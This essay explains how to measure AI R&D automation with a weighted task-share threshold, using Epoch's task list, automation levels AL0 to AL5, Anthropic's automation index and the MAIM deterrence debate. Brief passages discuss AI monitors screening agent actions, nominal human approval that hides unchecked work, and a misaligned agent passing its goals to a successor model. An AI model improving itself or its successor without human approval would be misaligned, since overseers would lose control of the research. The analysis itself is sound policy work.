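# Dividing AI research into tasks and weighting them to set an automation threshold

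## What a task-share threshold measures

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, efficient or safe, from choosing a question to training and testing a model. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use their own models for part of this work. Some policy proposals call for governments to act when AI research becomes "fully automated", meaning that AI does all of it. To apply such a rule, a government needs a way to tell when AI research has reached that point or is close to it. One way is to list the tasks of AI R&D, give each a weight, and calculate what share of the total weight belongs to tasks that AI does. A task-share threshold is a rule that requires some action, such as an inspection or a pause, once that share passes a stated value.

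### What a developer does in a research cycle

A frontier developer's main product is a large model, which it trains in one big run after many small experiments. In each experiment, a team tries a change on a small model and, if the change helps, includes it in the big run. Six kinds of work make up this cycle. For example, a team trying to fix a language model that keeps making mistakes in long calculations would do all six.

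- Ideation is producing the hypothesis or method to test, within a direction that someone has already chosen. A researcher suspects that the model has seen too few worked solutions in which the writer catches and corrects an error.
- Experiment design is turning the hypothesis into a test that could go either way. She settles on two small models, alike except that one trains on extra solutions of that sort, and picks the problems on which to compare them.
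- Coding is writing and repairing the programs. An engineer writes the script that generates the extra solutions and mixes them into the training data, then finds out why it crashes on the third file.
- Running experiments is getting the code through on the machines. Someone spreads the two runs over a few hundred chips, watches them overnight and restarts one when a machine fails.
- Analysis is working out what the results mean. The second model scores higher, and the team has to decide whether the gain is bigger than the difference between two identical runs with different random starting points.
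- Research direction is deciding which problems to pursue, what to stop, and where people and computing power go. The head of research decides that calculation matters more this quarter than image understanding, and moves chips from one team to the other.

The borders between tasks are conventions, and published task lists draw them differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, and groups ranking ideas with generating them. Separating coding and research direction from the other tasks helps in practice, because AI has moved into those two at very different speeds. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It lists engineering, especially coding, among the areas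 where AI systems appeared to provide the most value. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

### The formula

Give each task on the list a number i. Task i has a weight w, which is zero or more and expresses how much the task counts. It also has a mark a, which is 1 if AI does the task and 0 if people do. The task share S is then

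$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

or, in words, the weights of the automated tasks divided by the weights of all tasks. With two tasks of weight 3 and 1, and AI doing only the first, S is 3/4. Multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing, since only their proportions matter. If every task has the same weight, S is the unweighted share, a plain count of automated tasks over listed tasks.

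The mark a is crude because it must be 0 or 1, even when a person and an AI share a task. An employee of a frontier company told the same workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated exercises on which a model trains), far more than he could have made alone. It is unclear whether AI did that task or he did. Toner and colleagues deliberately draw no clean line between AI that helps a researcher and AI that replaces one, arguing that real workflows mix the two, but anyone applying the formula has to draw one. Finer scales exist, such as the six automation levels (AL0 to AL5) of the research institute Epoch AI, but anyone using one here still has to choose the level at which 0 turns into 1.

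Suppose a law sets the threshold at S = 0.9. When a laboratory crosses it, the tasks that AI does there carry at least nine tenths of the total weight. Depending on the weights, that may mean nine tenths of the pieces of work, of the hours that people used to spend, or of the wage bill. It does not mean that research goes ten times faster or that the laboratory no longer needs its researchers. S is a sum, so an automated task adds its full weight even if another task is a bottleneck that limits the whole output. The law also assumes that 0.9 is the right place to act given the danger, which could be false even if the share were measured perfectly.

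S equals 1 only when AI does every task with nonzero weight, whatever the weights are. A rule about "fully automated" research therefore needs only a list of tasks and a test for automation, while a threshold below 1 also needs weights. Laboratories in very different positions can report the same value below 1. At 0.9, for example, the tenth that AI doesn't do may be writing up results in one laboratory and deciding what to build next in another.

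### Why a government might want one

The main attraction of a task-share threshold is early warning. Participants at the 2025 workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration of AI research is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and deserves preparation now. Toner and colleagues describe how it could take governments by surprise because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Research could then speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the companies. They expect growing automation to reduce people's control over the research process and leave less time to notice and correct problems. Outsiders' knowledge of this automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

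A task share can show progress towards full automation, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no test stays "no" until the very end. A regulator who saw the share go from 40% to 60% to 80% would know that automation was increasing, though not yet how much it mattered. Chan and colleagues list decisions for which policymakers may need such data: what reporting to require, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and how to fit regulatory thresholds to the real pace of automation. A mandatory minimum of human involvement comes close to a cap on S. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking many measures together, including how researchers spend their time and how spending divides between labour and capital, because no single measure tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

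Some red lines in this area depend on human permission, which S does not measure. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recall one that a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested in 2024, that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. A laboratory where AI does 95% of the weighted work could respect this line if people help with and approve each improvement, while a laboratory with a share of 20% crosses it if one system alters its successor's training without anyone's approval.

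Governments have begun to discuss related questions. According to a column in The Korea Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the AI safety framework that China released in September 2026 includes a warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" which could exceed human control. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the two governments would first have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He and other experts interviewed there proposed events as triggers, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's systems or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and none proposed a degree of automation.

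### Automated research as a ground for sabotage

The proposal that attaches the most serious consequences to automated AI research is also the least exactly worded. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities.

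They most wanted to deter what they call an "intelligence recursion". The paper defines this as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). An appendix also lists "fully autonomous AI R&D" as a critical capability, alongside expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. Soon after publication, Hendrycks gave an example of a red line in a post on X: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expected a recursion to take months and thought rivals could detect and disrupt it.

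None of this wording includes a percentage or a list of tasks. The only quantities are the size of the fleet and the time a recursion would take. In the formula, the threshold is S = 1, with the tasks left unspecified.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, criticised this point in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that deterrence works only if the unwanted act cannot happen without crossing the red line, and if the deterring state can both monitor the line and communicate it clearly. He found the line in *Superintelligence Strategy* "not precisely defined" and raised three problems with using full automation instead. First, it comes too late, because a state that reacts once automated researchers are at work has almost no margin left. Second, it invites what strategists call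 salami slicing, in which a rival advances in steps too small to justify a response, and AI's contribution to research does grow smoothly. Third, a foreign government cannot easily see it. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would win states the right to inspect, but a state needs the inspections before it can know when to carry out the threat.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025) made similar complaints in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listing unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, is also about how hard it is to watch a rival's progress.

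Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025. They kept recursion as the red line, saying that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if "a huge fleet of AIs" in a rival state were "fully autonomously engineering the next generation of AI". They wrote that most projections put superintelligence months to years after recursion, which leaves time to react. They also argued that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the limit. Law relies on imprecise words like "reasonable". They conceded that a line can be too vague to be useful, and gave "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. They allowed that inspection and verification could later support finer restrictions.

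The comparison with cyberattacks seems weak. When a power grid fails, everyone knows that something has happened, and the argument is about how to respond. Research automation happens gradually inside a company, and two governments acting in good faith could disagree about whether "fully" applies. That is a reason to want a number. But Hendrycks and Khoja's unease about precision is not simply evasion, and some AI researchers share it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion that prompted it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A task share is about as concrete as a red line can be, so the first researcher's objection applies fully to it.

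Other proposals avoid relying on a task-share threshold. Abecassis would set an earlier threshold based on things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting progress before systems able to automate AI research exist, so a high task share would mean the agreement had already failed. Frelinger and Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, prefer to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which would reduce the need for a threshold (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

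If a state threatens to use force when a threshold is crossed, where the threshold is set matters a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as most worth considering when there is substantive evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is imminent, and warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worried about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. A state that wants some margin has to act before S reaches 1, and any threshold below 1 depends on how the tasks are weighted.

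### Laboratory A

No developer publishes the figures the formula needs, so the table uses made-up numbers for an invented laboratory, kept round to make the arithmetic easy. An item is one finished piece of work, such as a program, a completed run or a decision about direction. The hours are those people spent on each kind of work before AI took over any of it, because present-day hours would shrink as automation advanced, and so would the weights. The cost is the laboratory's cost for an hour of those people's time.

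| Kind of work | Items per week | Human hours per week before automation | Cost per hour | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 450 | $150 | AI |
| Running experiments | 25 | 200 | $100 | AI |
| Analysis | 13 | 150 | $150 | AI |
| Experiment design | 7 | 100 | $200 | AI |
| Ideation | 4 | 60 | $300 | People |
| Research direction | 1 | 40 | $600 | People |

People in Laboratory A still come up with the ideas and decide what the laboratory works on. AI designs the experiments, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. In the formula, a is 1 for the first four rows and 0 for the last two. The weights could come from the items, the hours, or the hours multiplied by their cost.

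## Dividing AI research into tasks

AI does four of the six rows in Laboratory A's table, or 67%. The same table lists 100 finished items a week, and AI does 95 of them, or 95%. The 28-point gap comes entirely from how finely the list divides the work. A task-share threshold therefore depends first on a task taxonomy, an ordered list that divides AI R&D into kinds of work and then into tasks. There are several sensible ways to draw one up.

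### Where to cut

Laboratory A's rows follow the steps of the research cycle. This division helps identify bottlenecks because each step passes something to the next. If AI speeds up coding while people still analyse every result by hand, the list shows that work will pile up at analysis. Chan and colleagues use four steps of this kind: ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. The drawback is that researchers don't keep to the order. Someone who glances at half-finished results, suspects a bug and changes the code has gone through three steps in ten minutes, which are hard to record separately on a time sheet.

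A list could instead follow the stages of building a model. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text by predicting what comes next. In post-training, further training on chosen examples and rewards turns it into something people can use. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A list by stage makes it easier to see where AI helps build its own successor. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. AI agents generate and filter pre-training data, and they supply the reward signal in post-training. The researchers worry that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could pass its misalignment on to the next model. A list by step would include both jobs under coding or running experiments, which makes them harder to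 notice.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, divides the work in nearly this way. It rates AI's autonomy separately for the model's architecture, its learning algorithm, experimentation and deployment. On its five-level scale, experimentation and deployment reached level 4, where AI works independently within objectives that people set. Architecture and learning algorithm design were generally at level 2 and never exceeded level 3. The contributors rated their own project, so the ratings are informed but not independently checked. Still, a single "design" category would have combined designing a new learning algorithm with designing a routine test.

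Economists usually divide work by occupation. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each one involves. Because governments already count workers and wages by occupation, economists can easily turn judgements about tasks into estimates for the whole economy, such as the share of American workers whose jobs language models might change. The O\*NET Center's *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* covers 19 major studies, most of which rate AI's effect on tasks, skills or job vacancies and then combine the ratings for each occupation. Job titles are a poor way to divide the work inside an AI company, though, because one applied scientist may design a model, write its production code and agree on its release with a product team.

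A company can also start from records of what its staff did, as Anthropic did for its own index of AI-led research. Records include quantities, as well as work that nobody would think to list. But only the company can make such a list, and an outsider can't easily check it. Records also overrepresent work that leaves a trace. Ten small code changes leave ten entries, while a conversation in which the head of research drops a project may leave none.

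### Epoch AI's list

O\*NET's tasks are too broad for AI research. The closest occupation it covers is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks, starting with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho point out that almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. In Laboratory A, this one task would cover coding and much of experiment design and analysis, and the formula would need a single mark for all of it. Denain and his colleagues don't blame O\*NET for this, because it was designed before language models existed and was meant to describe the whole American economy. They propose a separate task list for AI R&D.

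The task list was meant to have several uses. When a benchmark score rises, the list shows which parts of the job the benchmark covers and which it leaves out. Researchers could answer surveys about how much AI helps them with each task, and companies could sort their logs of AI use into the same categories so that they report in the same terms. Forecasters could also track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, which would give them a new trend to extrapolate.

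The three compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and gave each task one of Epoch's six automation levels. It has more than sixty tasks, with descriptions and examples in a companion document. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an entry in a technology glossary, credits interviews with AI researchers, but Epoch's account of the list doesn't mention any. Epoch interviewed researchers in 2024 for an earlier study with a different purpose.

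The six task categories are Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The table compares them with the six kinds of work in Laboratory A, using the plain descriptions in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The match is approximate. For example, ranking ideas could fit equally well under Decide or Design.

| Epoch's category | What it covers | Nearest kind of work in Laboratory A |
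|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing research directions | Research direction |
| Design | Designing approaches | Ideation and experiment design |
| Build | Building code and datasets | Coding |
| Run | Running experiments | Running experiments |
| Analyze | Analysing results | Analysis |
| Communicate | Communicating findings | None |

In Laboratory A, people produce the ideas and AI designs the experiments, so neither 0 nor 1 is an accurate mark for the design category. Marking it 0 means AI does three of the laboratory's five categories, or 60%, while marking it 1 means AI does four, or 80%. Epoch's list has finer levels partly to avoid such cases.

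Each category splits into subcategories with their own inputs and outputs. The input to Run, for example, might be a benchmark with all its supporting software, and the output a set of final results. Run has three subcategories:

- Monitoring runs (4.1) means watching training, reinforcement learning and evaluation runs while they are in progress, catching problems as they appear and bringing the run back to health.
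- Hardware infrastructure operations (4.2) means keeping large clusters of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover from failures.
- Inference reliability engineering (4.3) means keeping the service that answers users stable and fast, and restoring it when it breaks.

Individual tasks come one level below the subcategories. The Run category is broader than the "running experiments" row in Laboratory A, which corresponds to 4.1 and part of 4.2. Subcategory 4.3 covers serving customers. Including it fits Epoch's aim of spanning a frontier company's whole research workflow, but anyone writing a rule would have to decide whether keeping a chatbot online counts as AI R&D. If it does, the weight of that row may depend partly on how popular the company's products are.

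Denain and his colleagues kept splitting a task as long as it had subtasks that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. Figures that OpenAI published five months later support this rule. In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that consist of monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that consist of launching them. Both jobs concern the same run and fit naturally under Run. The rate was 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. Averages over whole categories hide much of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

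One problem with the rule is that it requires the list-maker to forecast when AI will automate different kinds of work, which the list itself is partly meant to help forecast. Epoch also divided tasks more finely where they require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about such tasks. That makes sense for a list meant to inform a debate. But if every task counts equally, taste gets more weight simply because it is controversial, and the automated share is lower as long as people still do those tasks.

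The three authors considered organising the tasks by pre-training, post-training and inference but decided against it. Many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages, and others would fit under none, because real training is much messier than two separate phases. They add that such a list might still be workable. Listing tasks this way would raise AI's share in a plain count of Laboratory A's tasks. If the laboratory works on all three stages and repeats every kind of work except research direction under each, AI's four rows become twelve, ideation becomes three and research direction stays at one. AI then does 12 of 16 tasks, or 75%, instead of 67%.

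OpenAI has sorted its coding agents' activity into Epoch's six categories, and high-level planning was rare, according to Help Net Security. Logs of AI use don't show why. Researchers may do the planning themselves, or planning may take few sessions no matter who does it. Work that nobody gives to an agent never appears in its logs, so logs are a poor basis for deciding which tasks to list, though they are useful for adding data about the listed tasks.

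### Overlaps, gaps and tasks that disappear

Denain and his colleagues hope that later versions will come closer to being "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", with all work included and none counted twice. Overlap is hard to avoid. Repairing a script that crashes during a training run is both coding and part of monitoring the run. If both rows included the same 50 hours a week, Laboratory A's hours would total 1,050 instead of 1,000. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of AI agents. One assignment may involve searching, editing files, calculating and submitting a result, so a single score may not show which activity made the agent fail. The paper recommends letting one task belong to several activities and stating which of them the finished product really required.

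Leaving work off the list is a more serious error, because it can raise the automated share to 100%. People in Laboratory A spent 100 of the 1,000 weekly hours on the two kinds of work they still do. If the list omits research direction, the share of hours rises from 90% to 900/960, about 94%. If it also omits ideation, AI does everything on the list. Omissions can therefore trigger even a rule that requires full automation, though that rule may never trigger if people keep one trivial task that is on the list.

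A list of research tasks is likely to leave out coordination. Hua and colleagues grouped 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations. One is coordination, which they define as aligning people, constraints and timing around shared work, but they find that benchmarks tend to represent it as scheduling or passing tasks along. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that real workplace tasks, unlike well-defined test problems, connect to other tasks and to other people, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. Working that out is also work, but it has no natural place in a task list. A list built by following a single experiment from start to finish would also miss the division of computing power between teams, since no experiment produces that decision. Laboratory A puts it under research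 direction.

Automation also creates work. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes over more of the cycle, people may shift towards verifying that it designed and ran the experiments correctly. Pistillo and colleagues treat such review as a separate component, alongside doing the work and making the decisions. They divide the decisions into setting direction and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large pre-training run or the release of a model. These components can apply to any row in Laboratory A's table, since one party could do the work, another check it and a third approve it. Separating them also captures changes that a list of steps would miss. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week and that staff read about 50.

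Checking AI output also complicates the calculation. Suppose people in Laboratory A now spend 80 hours a week checking what AI produces. The table uses hours from before automation, when there was no AI output to check, so checking has a weight of zero and the automated share of hours stays at 90%. Adding the 80 hours would lower the share to 900/1,080, or 83%, but the total would then mix hours from two periods.

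Other tasks disappear. Epoch's example is to "write a memo summarizing key takeaways", which AI systems might never need to do if they have other ways of sharing what they know. Suppose Laboratory A's table has a seventh row for memos, weighted by the 50 hours a week that people used to spend on them, and people still write them. The automated share of hours is then 900/1,050, or 86%. Later, the agents begin to read one another's results directly and the memos stop. If the laboratory deletes the row, the share rises to 90%, though AI has taken over no additional work. If it keeps the row and marks it 0, the share can never reach 100%. If it marks the row 1, the share counts memo writing as automated, though nobody writes memos anymore.

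The list could also miss the important change entirely. In a note to its proposal, Epoch allows that future AI systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, in which case a list based on human workflows "would completely miss the action". Suppose Laboratory A lets its agents try, without any hypothesis, a hundred thousand small changes to a training recipe and keep whatever works. People would still do the ideation, so that task would be marked 0, even though the laboratory's best improvements came from the agents' trials. Dividing present-day work more carefully wouldn't prevent this, so the list would also need revising.

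Official task lists need revision even for ordinary jobs. The O\*NET Center publishes a file of new and reworded tasks, including "Coach staff on sales tactics", which was added in August 2025. O\*NET still seems to have gaps, judging by a Stanford project called TaskNet. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* describes how the researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed 2,726 reports of tasks into 202 statements. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and another 58 refined an existing entry. When the researchers tested both lists on reports from workers whose accounts they had not used, their own list covered 89% of the reported tasks and O\*NET covered 79%.

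The new list matched only 75% of O\*NET's tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), so each list contained tasks that the other lacked. When the researchers used their list to estimate how exposed the occupations are to AI, some estimates rose and others fell. An incomplete list therefore doesn't err in a predictable direction that a regulator could correct for when setting a threshold. The paper is preliminary and covers six occupations, but nobody has published a comparable check for Epoch's list, and AI research changes faster than most jobs.

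### Splitting and merging tasks

Even a list with no gaps or overlaps can give almost any unweighted share. Suppose it has N tasks, AI does k of them, and someone splits one of AI's tasks into n parts, all of which AI does. Both the number of automated tasks and the total grow by n − 1, so the unweighted share becomes

$$S = \frac{k + n - 1}{N + n - 1}$$

In Laboratory A, AI does k = 4 of N = 6 tasks, including coding. Splitting coding into five tasks raises the automated share from 4/6 to 8/10. Splitting it into sixteen raises the share to 19/21, just past a threshold of 0.9, and the share approaches 100% as coding is split further. Splitting a task that people do into n tasks lowers the share, because it adds n − 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

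Hours behave differently. Call the task that someone splits task j, with weight w and mark a, and give its parts weights that add up to w. The parts then contribute

$$w_{j1}a_j + w_{j2}a_j + \dots + w_{jn}a_j = (w_{j1} + w_{j2} + \dots + w_{jn})\,a_j = w_j a_j$$

to the top of the fraction, which is what the whole task contributed before, and the bottom doesn't change either. The 450 hours of coding remain 450 hours whether they stand in one row or sixteen. Cost works the same way: at $150 an hour, coding costs $67,500 a week however many rows share the bill. In the table below, the laboratory's work is identical in every line.

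| How the list divides Laboratory A's work | Tasks | Tasks AI does | Unweighted share | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original six kinds | 6 | 4 | 67% | 90% |
| Coding in five parts | 10 | 8 | 80% | 90% |
| Research direction in five parts | 10 | 4 | 40% | 90% |
| All but research direction repeated for three training stages | 16 | 12 | 75% | 90% |
| AI's four kinds merged into "engineering" | 3 | 1 | 33% | 90% |

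Whoever writes the task list can therefore decide whether a laboratory crosses the threshold. If a laboratory faced inspection at an unweighted share of 60%, the original six tasks would put it above the threshold, at 67%. Splitting research direction into "choosing problems" and "allocating chips" would lower its share to 4/7, or 57%, and bring it back under. A rival government that wanted grounds to act could instead split coding, which would raise the share. Both lists would describe the laboratory accurately.

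With hours as weights, splitting a task should change the share only when AI does part of the task and people do the rest. The earlier algebra assumed that AI does all of a task or none of it. Suppose an inspector looks into Laboratory A's 200 hours of running experiments and finds that AI handles the 140 hours of watching runs, while people still do the 60 hours of launching them. (In Laboratory A as first described, AI does both.) With a single row marked 1, all 200 hours counted as automated. Splitting that row in two lowers the share of hours from 90% to 84%, which is more accurate. Epoch's rule is designed to find tasks of this sort, and OpenAI's gap between monitoring and launching suggests that they are common. Used with hours, the rule improves the measurement. Used with a plain count, it also adds rows, so the share reflects both what the inspector found and the longer list.

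Counting finished items instead of rows doesn't solve the problem, because AI's share still depends on what counts as one item. Laboratory A counts each program as one item. If it counted each code change instead, and each program took ten changes, AI's total would rise from 95 items out of 100 to 545 out of 550, and its share from 95% to 99%. If it kept counting programs but recorded its weekly decision about direction as ten smaller decisions, AI's share would fall to 95 out of 109, or 87%.

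## Rating how far each task is automated

Once a regulator has a task list, someone has to judge how much of each task AI does and then choose the level of automation at which a task's value in the formula changes from 0 to 1.

### The six automation levels

Epoch AI rates the tasks on its list from 0 to 5. Anthropic has adopted this scale and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. The table describes each level for the task of analyzing whether the extra worked solutions helped the model with long calculations.

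| Level | Epoch's description | The analysis at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher compares the scores and works out the spread between identical runs herself. |
| AL1, marginal | Sometimes convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | She asks a chatbot which statistical test suits a small sample, then does the rest herself. |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes the code for the charts and drafts a summary of the scores. She checks every line. |
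| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI compares the runs and sorts the errors by type, one request at a time. She decides which comparisons matter and writes the conclusion. |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks whether the extra solutions helped. AI fetches the results, tests the difference and writes a verdict. She sees that it used the wrong baseline, sends it back and approves the second version. |
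| AL5, autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | When the runs finish, AI analyses them and records the result, and the next experiment builds on it. Nobody asked for the analysis and nobody checks it. |

The levels measure different things. AL0 depends on whether anyone uses AI at all, AL2 on whether it speeds up or improves the work, and AL3 to AL5 mostly on who makes the decisions. A higher rating therefore doesn't have to mean faster research. An agent that does a week's analysis in a minute stays at AL3 if a person has to make every decision, while a slow agent that nobody supervises is at AL5.

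The levels are also only ranks. The step from AL3 to AL4 may not be as large as the step from AL1 to AL2, so an average level has no clear meaning. A laboratory with half its work at AL1 and half at AL5 has the same average, 3, as one with all its work at AL3.

Anthropic and Epoch also seem to mean different things by AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at Anthropic's AL5 would find a problem, decide how to address it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without a human in the loop. Epoch allows a little human involvement and rates one task at a time. Under Epoch's wording, monitoring a training run reaches AL5 when an agent watches the run, fixes the faults and rarely calls a person. Under the wording Mint reports, a task could hardly qualify if it starts after a person has chosen the problem, as most of the work in Laboratory A does.

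### Choosing the cut-off

Let ℓ be a task's automation level and L the cut-off. The mark a is then 1 when ℓ is at least L, and the task share becomes

$$S_L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[\ell_i \ge L]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Raising the cut-off can only lower the share or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the four kinds of work that AI does in Laboratory A are all at AL4, meaning people make a high-level request and approve the result. Research direction is at AL1, and ideation is at AL2 because researchers use AI to sharpen their own hypotheses. Weighted by hours, the share of work at or above the cut-off is 100% for a cut-off of AL1, 96% for AL2, 90% for AL3 or AL4, and 0% for AL5.

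At AL3, a person still makes the decisions and does the assembling, so a cut-off there is hard to reconcile with the word "automated". The automated share would also rise most of the way early, leaving a regulator little further change to track as people withdraw. A cut-off at AL5 fits the "fully autonomous" research that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to deter. However, the share would stay at zero while AI moved from assisting with research to leading it, so it would give no early warning. AL4 seems the best choice for a warning, since the share would rise while people can still intervene. If the aim is to forbid AI from improving itself without human approval, the line has to fall between AL4 and AL5.

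That line depends on what supervision involves in practice. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead, they build tools to keep track of the agents and monitor the work in bulk. Mint reports that an automated monitor also screened every agent action before execution, covering more than a billion decisions in August, and blocked about one in 47,000.

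Suppose the researcher in the table approves forty analyses a day but opens only two of them. All forty are nominally at AL4, but the thirty-eight she doesn't open are effectively at AL5. A company could stay below a threshold set at AL5 indefinitely by keeping a person in the approving role. A rule could make this harder by defining AL4 by something an inspector can check, such as the fraction of outputs that a person opened or sent back.

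### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) applies Epoch's scale to the company's own research. It introduces an R&D Automation Index, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Most of the AI it covers is Claude, Anthropic's own model.

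Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, for 20% of its staff in each week of July 2026. It grouped related tasks into 542 nodes and then kept the list fixed. A Claude research agent gathered evidence about how the company did the work in each node, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation level. Staff also rated work, so Anthropic could compare their ratings with the judge's.

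Freezing the list prevents the share from rising because someone split coding into sixteen rows. It also applies the July 2026 list to every other month. The published chart goes back to August 2025, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The July 2026 records would not include work that AI had already made unnecessary or kinds of work invented later.

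A one-in-five sample of staff is more likely to miss tasks that few people do. Over four weeks, Anthropic would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of missing a job that only one person does if it sampled a new fifth of its staff each week, and an 80% chance if it followed the same fifth throughout. This method is therefore more likely to miss research direction than coding, because only a few people decide which projects to stop, while thousands can write code.

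By August 2026, over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL3 or above, 26% was at AL4 or above, and none was at AL5. In February, less than 1% had been at AL4. The table applies two thresholds to the August figures.

| Cut-off | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 | Past a threshold of 25%? | Past a threshold of 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3 | Over 90% | Yes | Yes |
| AL4 | 26% | Yes | No |
| AL5 | 0% | No | No |

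The same ratings therefore support the claim that Anthropic has automated nearly all its research, about a quarter of it, or none, depending on which level counts as automated. If a law required an inspection at "90% automated" and its drafters meant AL3, the inspection would already be due.

The cut-off is easily lost when people repeat the numbers. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of staff's work. That 90% includes the 26%, although "also" could suggest that they are separate. About 64% of the work is therefore at AL3, where people still direct it closely, and up to 10% is below AL3.

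The meaning of the 26% depends on how the nodes are weighted. If every node counts equally, Claude leads about 141 of the 542 nodes. If nodes are weighted by the number of tasks they contain, Claude leads about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks. Weighting by hours or salaries would change the meaning again. Mint and Ghaffary both report the figure as a share of "work" or "R&D" without naming a unit.

### How well raters agree

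Anthropic found that Claude and staff members chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. When two staff members rated the same work, they chose the same level only 35% of the time.

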